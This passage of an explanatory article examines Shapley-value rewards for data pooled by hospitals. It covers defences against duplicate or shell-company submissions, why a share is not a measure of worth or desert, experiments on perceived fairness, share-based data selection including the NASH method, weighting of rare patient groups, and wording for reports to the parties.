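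| Second hospital's submission | First hospital's expected share | Second hospital's expected share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True data | 1.91 bits | 1.91 bits | 3.83 bits |
| Two copies under one name | 1.93 bits | 1.71 bits | 3.64 bits |
| One copy under each of two names | 1.45 bits | 2.19 bits | 3.64 bits |

Both kinds of copying make the joint model worse. The second hospital bears the loss if it uses one name, but with two names it gains and the first hospital loses, because the extra identity raises the second hospital's combined Shapley value by more than the copy's effect on the score lowers it.

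Sim and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because the mediator can check identities, for example by business registration number. That would stop someone from joining as a made-up hospital, but shell companies also have registration numbers, so the mediator needs to know who owns and controls each party.

### Choosing a defence

| Threat | Defence | Fairness condition given up |
|---|---|---|
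| Copies under several names | Verify ownership and merge related parties | None |
| The same, if ownership is unverifiable | Banzhaf or Robust Shapley value, without scaling | Efficiency: some of the value remains unpaid |
| The same, if parties have cash | A fee for each identity | Zero reward for useless data: such a party pays for its model |
| Data split among shell companies | Faithful Group Shapley Value, with a check for duplicate records | Symmetry between parties with equally useful datasets |
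| False updates in federated learning | Truth-Shapley | Symmetry between equally useful blocks owned by different parties |
| False or degraded data | Log-likelihood on a hidden validation set, at a fixed price | Efficiency relative to a fixed budget |
| The same, without a separate validation set | Test each party on the others' held-back data | Symmetry, because parties face slightly different tests |

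A few hospitals that pool their data through a trusted mediator can keep the ordinary Shapley value, with hospitals as the players, if the mediator verifies ownership and scores the data on a hidden validation set at a fixed price. The mediator should also search for duplicate records, since the score deters duplication only weakly. An open market with anonymous sellers cannot verify ownership, so it should use a rule that resists copying and return to the buyer any money not paid to sellers.

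## What a Shapley share does and does not tell

In the running example, B's Shapley value of 3 is the amount B adds to the project's value when it joins, averaged over all orders of joining. It is not what the project would lose without B, what B's data is worth, or what B deserves.

### Losing a party, or getting more from it

B and C both have a share of 3, but the value of the pooled data would fall from 10 to 9 if B left and to 7 if C left. If the project could keep only one of them alongside A, it should keep C. The loss when several parties leave can also differ from the sum of their shares. If B and C both left, the value would fall by 4, although their shares total 6. To plan for a departure, the mediator should look up the value of the coalition that would remain.

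A share also does not measure how much value more data from the same party would add. In the earlier example, two hospitals each had 100 measurements of the same quantity and an expected share of 1.91 bits. Another 100 measurements from either hospital would raise the total by only 0.29 bits, because the first 200 already determine the quantity fairly well.

### The same data with different partners

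If A had never joined, B's share would be 5 instead of 3. If a fourth hospital joined with an exact copy of C's data, C's share would fall from 3 to 1.5. In both cases the party's share would change even though its data stayed the same. A party therefore cannot quote its share from one project as a price in the next. Nor does a low share prove that a party's data is poor, since the project may already have had plenty of similar records.

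### Cost, effort and desert

Under the symmetry axiom, a party's share depends only on its effect on the model, not on its costs, effort or need. The hospital with the fewest patients may need the joint model most and still have the smallest share.

One could reply that a party deserves whatever its data adds. Economists and philosophers have long argued about the same claim for wages. In a perfectly competitive market, a worker's wage equals their marginal product, the extra output from employing one more such worker. According to Justice Everywhere's *Talents and Wages*, the economist Gregory Mankiw holds that this income is rightfully the worker's, and not only an incentive. In a passage quoted in *Marginal Productivity Theory versus* (2025), the philosopher John Rawls wrote that such pay "offhand" strikes us as fair, because it appeals to the traditional idea that people own the fruits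 of their labour.

The Shapley value makes this argument more precise. As *Individual contribution and just compensation* (2009) points out, it is the only symmetric and efficient rule under which a factor's share of joint output depends solely on its own contribution.

The difficulty is in the words "its own contribution". Heath, in *On the Very Idea of a Just Wage*, rejects the view that marginal productivity measures what an individual worker contributes. He calls it a "cockroach idea", Paul Krugman's term for an idea that keeps coming back however often people refute it. Rawls also rejected contribution as a principle of justice, partly because a person's contribution depends on how many others offer similar talents. The LPE Project's *You Didn't Earn That* adds that one worker's marginal product depends partly on what the other workers produce.

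Shapley shares have the same feature. In the earlier example, one hospital has scans, another has the matching diagnoses, and each gets half of their joint value of 1. If eight more hospitals join with the same diagnoses, the hospital with the scans has done nothing to deserve a larger share, but its share rises to nine tenths, and the nine with the diagnoses get 1/90 each.

This is a good objection to calling a share deserved, but it is weaker against using shares as rewards, because a project may have reason to offer more for scarce data whether or not the data's owner deserves more.

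### What people consider fair

In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) asked people to divide money among three others, with nothing at stake for themselves. The recipients had answered trivia questions to earn objects such as shoes and bicycle wheels, which had value only when combined with another recipient's objects. The people dividing the money saw what each combination was worth.

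Their average choices put a weight of about 37 per cent on the Shapley value and the rest on an equal split. Handing out the same objects at random instead of as quiz prizes made little difference. In a third version, about hypothetical musicians, the weight on the Shapley value was roughly 55 per cent. One trio of musicians could earn $900, while its three possible duos could earn $800, $600 and $400. The Shapley values are $400, $300 and $200, and a weight of 55 per cent gives $355, $300 and $245.

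Participants also paid recipients who added nothing to any combination. Sim and colleagues (2020) cite an earlier version of this experiment as a study of fairness conditions like theirs, but their first condition, F1, requires a reward of zero for such recipients.

Every recipient in these experiments had a stand-alone value of zero, which is rarely true of hospitals. *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games* (d'Eon and Larson, 2020) removed this restriction. Online participants divided 60 pieces of gold among three video game players. In one case, player A could earn 10 alone and the others could earn nothing alone, although A and B both had a Shapley value of 25 and C had 10. Most divisions lay between an equal split and giving everything to A. Participants usually gave interchangeable players equal rewards, but only 11 per cent of divisions gave nothing to a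 player who added nothing.

The setting may have influenced the answers, since one participant remarked that players of such games usually split their loot evenly. Even so, the mediator should expect B to complain about getting the same as C, because B's data is worth 5 on its own and C's only 3. Explaining beforehand how the rule treats overlapping data would help, while no one has yet seen the shares.

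### Different projects with the same shares

Three parties have seven coalition values but only three Shapley shares, so very different value functions can give the same shares. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* illustrates this with three parties and a validation set drawn equally from three sources.

| Coalition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
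| First project | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Second project | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first project, each party has data from a different source. In the second, parties 1 and 2 both have the same data from two sources, and party 3 has data from the remaining one. Every party's Shapley share is 1/3 in both projects. But removing either party 1 or party 2 alone from the second project would not affect the model, while removing party 3 would reduce the value by a third.

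In the running example, a different set of values can also produce the same shares. Suppose A, B and C were worth 3, 2 and 3 alone, the pairs AB, AC and BC were worth 9, 8 and 7, and all three together were worth 10. The shares would still be 4, 3 and 3, but A and B would be the best pair, whereas they are the worst pair in the original example.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* proves this formally. Without assumptions about v, no method that uses only the shares to judge which of two coalitions has the better data can score higher than a coin toss in the worst case. The score is the sum of two probabilities of a correct answer: the lowest over all cases where the first coalition's data is at least as good, and the lowest over all cases where the second's is better. A coin toss scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

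The proof uses pairs of value functions like those above, which have the same shares but rank the two coalitions in opposite orders. A method that sees only the shares must treat both cases alike. If it has a 70 per cent chance of being right in one case, it has a 30 per cent chance in the other. The result extends to leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value. (It needs at least three parties. With two, the difference between the shares equals the difference between the stand-alone values, so the shares do show whose data is better alone.)

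### When shares help to choose data

The theorem matters because engineers often use Shapley values to select training data, keeping the records or datasets with the highest values. In the running example, the shares of A and B total 7, and the pair is worth 7. The shares of A and C also total 7, but that pair is worth 9. The shares of B and C total 6, and that pair is worth 8. Ranking the pairs by their total shares therefore ties the best pair with the worst and puts the second-best pair last.

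The theorem covers every conceivable value function, however, and shares work well for some kinds. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* proves two such cases:

- **Clean and faulty data.** If replacing a faulty record with a clean one never makes a model worse, and there are k clean records, the k records with the highest shares form the best set of that size.
- **A single scale of quality.** If each record has a fixed weight, and a set's value depends only on the sum of its weights and never falls as that sum rises, the highest shares give the best set of any size.

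The running example does not fit the second case. C has the lowest value alone, so it would need the smallest weight, but the pair without C has the lowest value of any pair.

Chi and colleagues (2025) give a further guarantee for monotone value functions with diminishing returns. It depends on the curvature c, the largest fraction by which any party's contribution falls when it joins last instead of first. The set of parties with the highest Shapley shares is worth at least (1 − c)² times as much as the best set of the same size. In the running example, B adds 5 when it joins first and 1 when it joins last, so c is 0.8 and the guaranteed value is only 4 per cent of the best set's value.

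Experiments in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* agree with the theory. On datasets without added errors, selecting by share was only slightly better than random selection, or worse. When many records had wrong labels, selecting by share came close to or beat the best of 50,000 random selections. Shares are therefore much more useful for finding faulty records than for choosing among good ones.

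*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* replies that training a model does not produce arbitrary value functions, and proposes a selection method called NASH. Two records can have the same share of overall accuracy even though one may help to diagnose young patients and the other old ones. NASH therefore calculates a record's Shapley value separately for each validation case, scoring a coalition 1 if its model gets that case right and 0 if not. This takes no extra training, because the mediator already needs those results to calculate accuracy.

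For each validation case, NASH adds up the values of the selected records to get a total, t. Simply adding these totals across cases would bring back the ordinary shares, because the Shapley value is linear. NASH instead looks for the selection that maximises

Σ −exp(−λt),

where the sum runs over the validation cases and λ (lambda) is a positive setting. Raising a low total improves this score more than raising a high one by the same amount, so the method favours records that help with cases the selection does not yet cover. It adds one record at a time, always choosing the one that improves the score most.

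The second project in the table shows how this helps. Parties 1 and 2 each have values of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 on cases from the three sources, and party 3 has values of 0, 0 and 1. Selecting parties 1 and 2 gives totals of 1, 1 and 0, while selecting parties 1 and 3 gives 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Both add up to 2, but NASH ranks parties 1 and 3 higher for every positive λ. With λ = 1, the score is −1.74 for parties 1 and 2 and −1.58 for parties 1 and 3. In the first project all pairs tie, as they should.

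The theory behind NASH assumes that a training record never helps with a validation case in one coalition and harms it in another. In a test on one dataset, at most 0.16 per cent of any training record's sampled contributions violated this assumption. NASH selected better data than random selection and ordinary Shapley values in every main comparison, which included simple classifiers and two language models. It also did so when the researchers added wrong labels. Most of these comparisons used validation accuracy, which the method is designed to raise, so they are weaker evidence about performance on new cases.

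NASH is a method for selecting data and does not set payments for it. What a record adds to the NASH score depends on which records are already selected, so paying by that amount would again make payments depend on joining order. With only a few parties, the mediator can choose between coalitions by comparing their measured values.

### Rare data and small groups

A breakdown by type of patient is also useful for rewards. Suppose only one clinic has data on a rare condition. Its records raise accuracy for patients with that condition by 40 percentage points and do not affect accuracy for anyone else. The other parties' data raises accuracy for everyone else by 30 points but does not improve it for patients with the condition.

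| Weight of the rare condition in the validation set | Clinic's share in points | Total gain in points | Clinic's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | 30.2 | 3% |
| 20% | 8 | 32 | 25% |
| 50% | 20 | 35 | 57% |

The clinic's data is the same in every row. If the validation set mirrors the whole population, the clinic gets a very small share, even though its patients benefit more from the project than anyone else. If the validation set gives both groups equal weight, the clinic becomes the largest contributor. Neither weighting is neutral, and the parties should choose one according to whom the model is meant to serve.

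A random validation sample of 1,000 patients would include only about 20 with the condition, and an accuracy of 90 per cent measured on 20 patients has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With 200 such patients, the error falls to about 2 points. The mediator can collect these extra cases and still give the group whatever weight the parties have agreed.

Because the Shapley value is linear, the mediator can also split each party's total into a share for each group without training more models. These shares would show that the clinic's total is low because its patients have little weight, not because its records are poor.

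### Shares that vary with the sample

So far, each party has supplied one fixed dataset. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* considers a market in which hospitals provide a random batch of 500 patient records for each query instead of their whole databases. The coalition values, and therefore the shares, change with the batches. A hospital's share is then a random quantity whose mean describes its typical contribution and whose variance describes how much the contribution changes from batch to batch.

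In a small example with three parties, the estimated shares are 2.5, 2 and 4.5 with the first set of data and 2, 3.5 and 2.5 with the second. The means are 2.25, 2.75 and 3.5, and the variances are 0.125, 1.125 and 2. The third party has the highest mean but also the least stable share, and the second party overtakes it in the second round. (Each estimate uses only two orders of joining, so part of the variation comes from the choice of orders.)

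Averaging over more sets of fresh data makes the estimated means more reliable. In tests with ten parties, using 200 sets instead of 10 reduced the variance of these estimates by about 94 per cent on wine quality data and 95 per cent on artificial data.

If access to fresh records is limited, each party can supply one larger pool, from which the mediator draws repeatedly. With a limit of 2,500 records in total, this cut the variance of the estimated means on the wine data by a factor of about 10 to 24. But repeated draws from one pool do not capture how the result would change with a different pool, so the shares can look more stable than they are.

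How much this variance matters for payment depends on what the parties have agreed to reward. If the agreement covers particular records that the hospitals have already delivered, the variance need not affect the reward, because it describes data that a hospital might have supplied but did not. If the agreement covers continuing access to a database, the mean share over several batches is a better basis for payment than the share from a single batch, which may be high or low by chance. The variance also helps a buyer tell a lasting difference between two hospitals from a chance one.

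### Wording for a report to the parties

The mediator should avoid phrases such as "B's data is worth 3" or "B is responsible for 30 per cent of the model", because they leave out the other parties and the measure. It should give B's stand-alone value and the loss if B left alongside the share, since readers may otherwise take the share for one of these. A report to B could read as follows (the figures for patient groups and for repeated samples are invented):

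> The pooled data of A, B and C has a value of 10 on the measure in our agreement. B's Shapley share is 3, the average amount that B's data adds over all the orders in which the three parties could have joined. B therefore receives 30 per cent of the £500,000 budget, or £150,000. B's data alone has a value of 5, but its share is lower because its data overlaps with A's and the rule divides the overlap equally between them. If B left now, the value would fall from 10 to 9. Of B's 3 units, 2.4 come from better predictions for adults and 0.6 from better predictions for children, using the weights in the agreement. When we repeated the calculation with different random samples of each party's records, B's share was between 2.6 and 3.4 in 95 per cent of cases. The share applies only to this project, with these parties and this measure. Without A, it would have been 5. It does not measure what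 B spent on collecting the data, how hard B worked or how much B needs the model, and it does not predict what further data from B would add.
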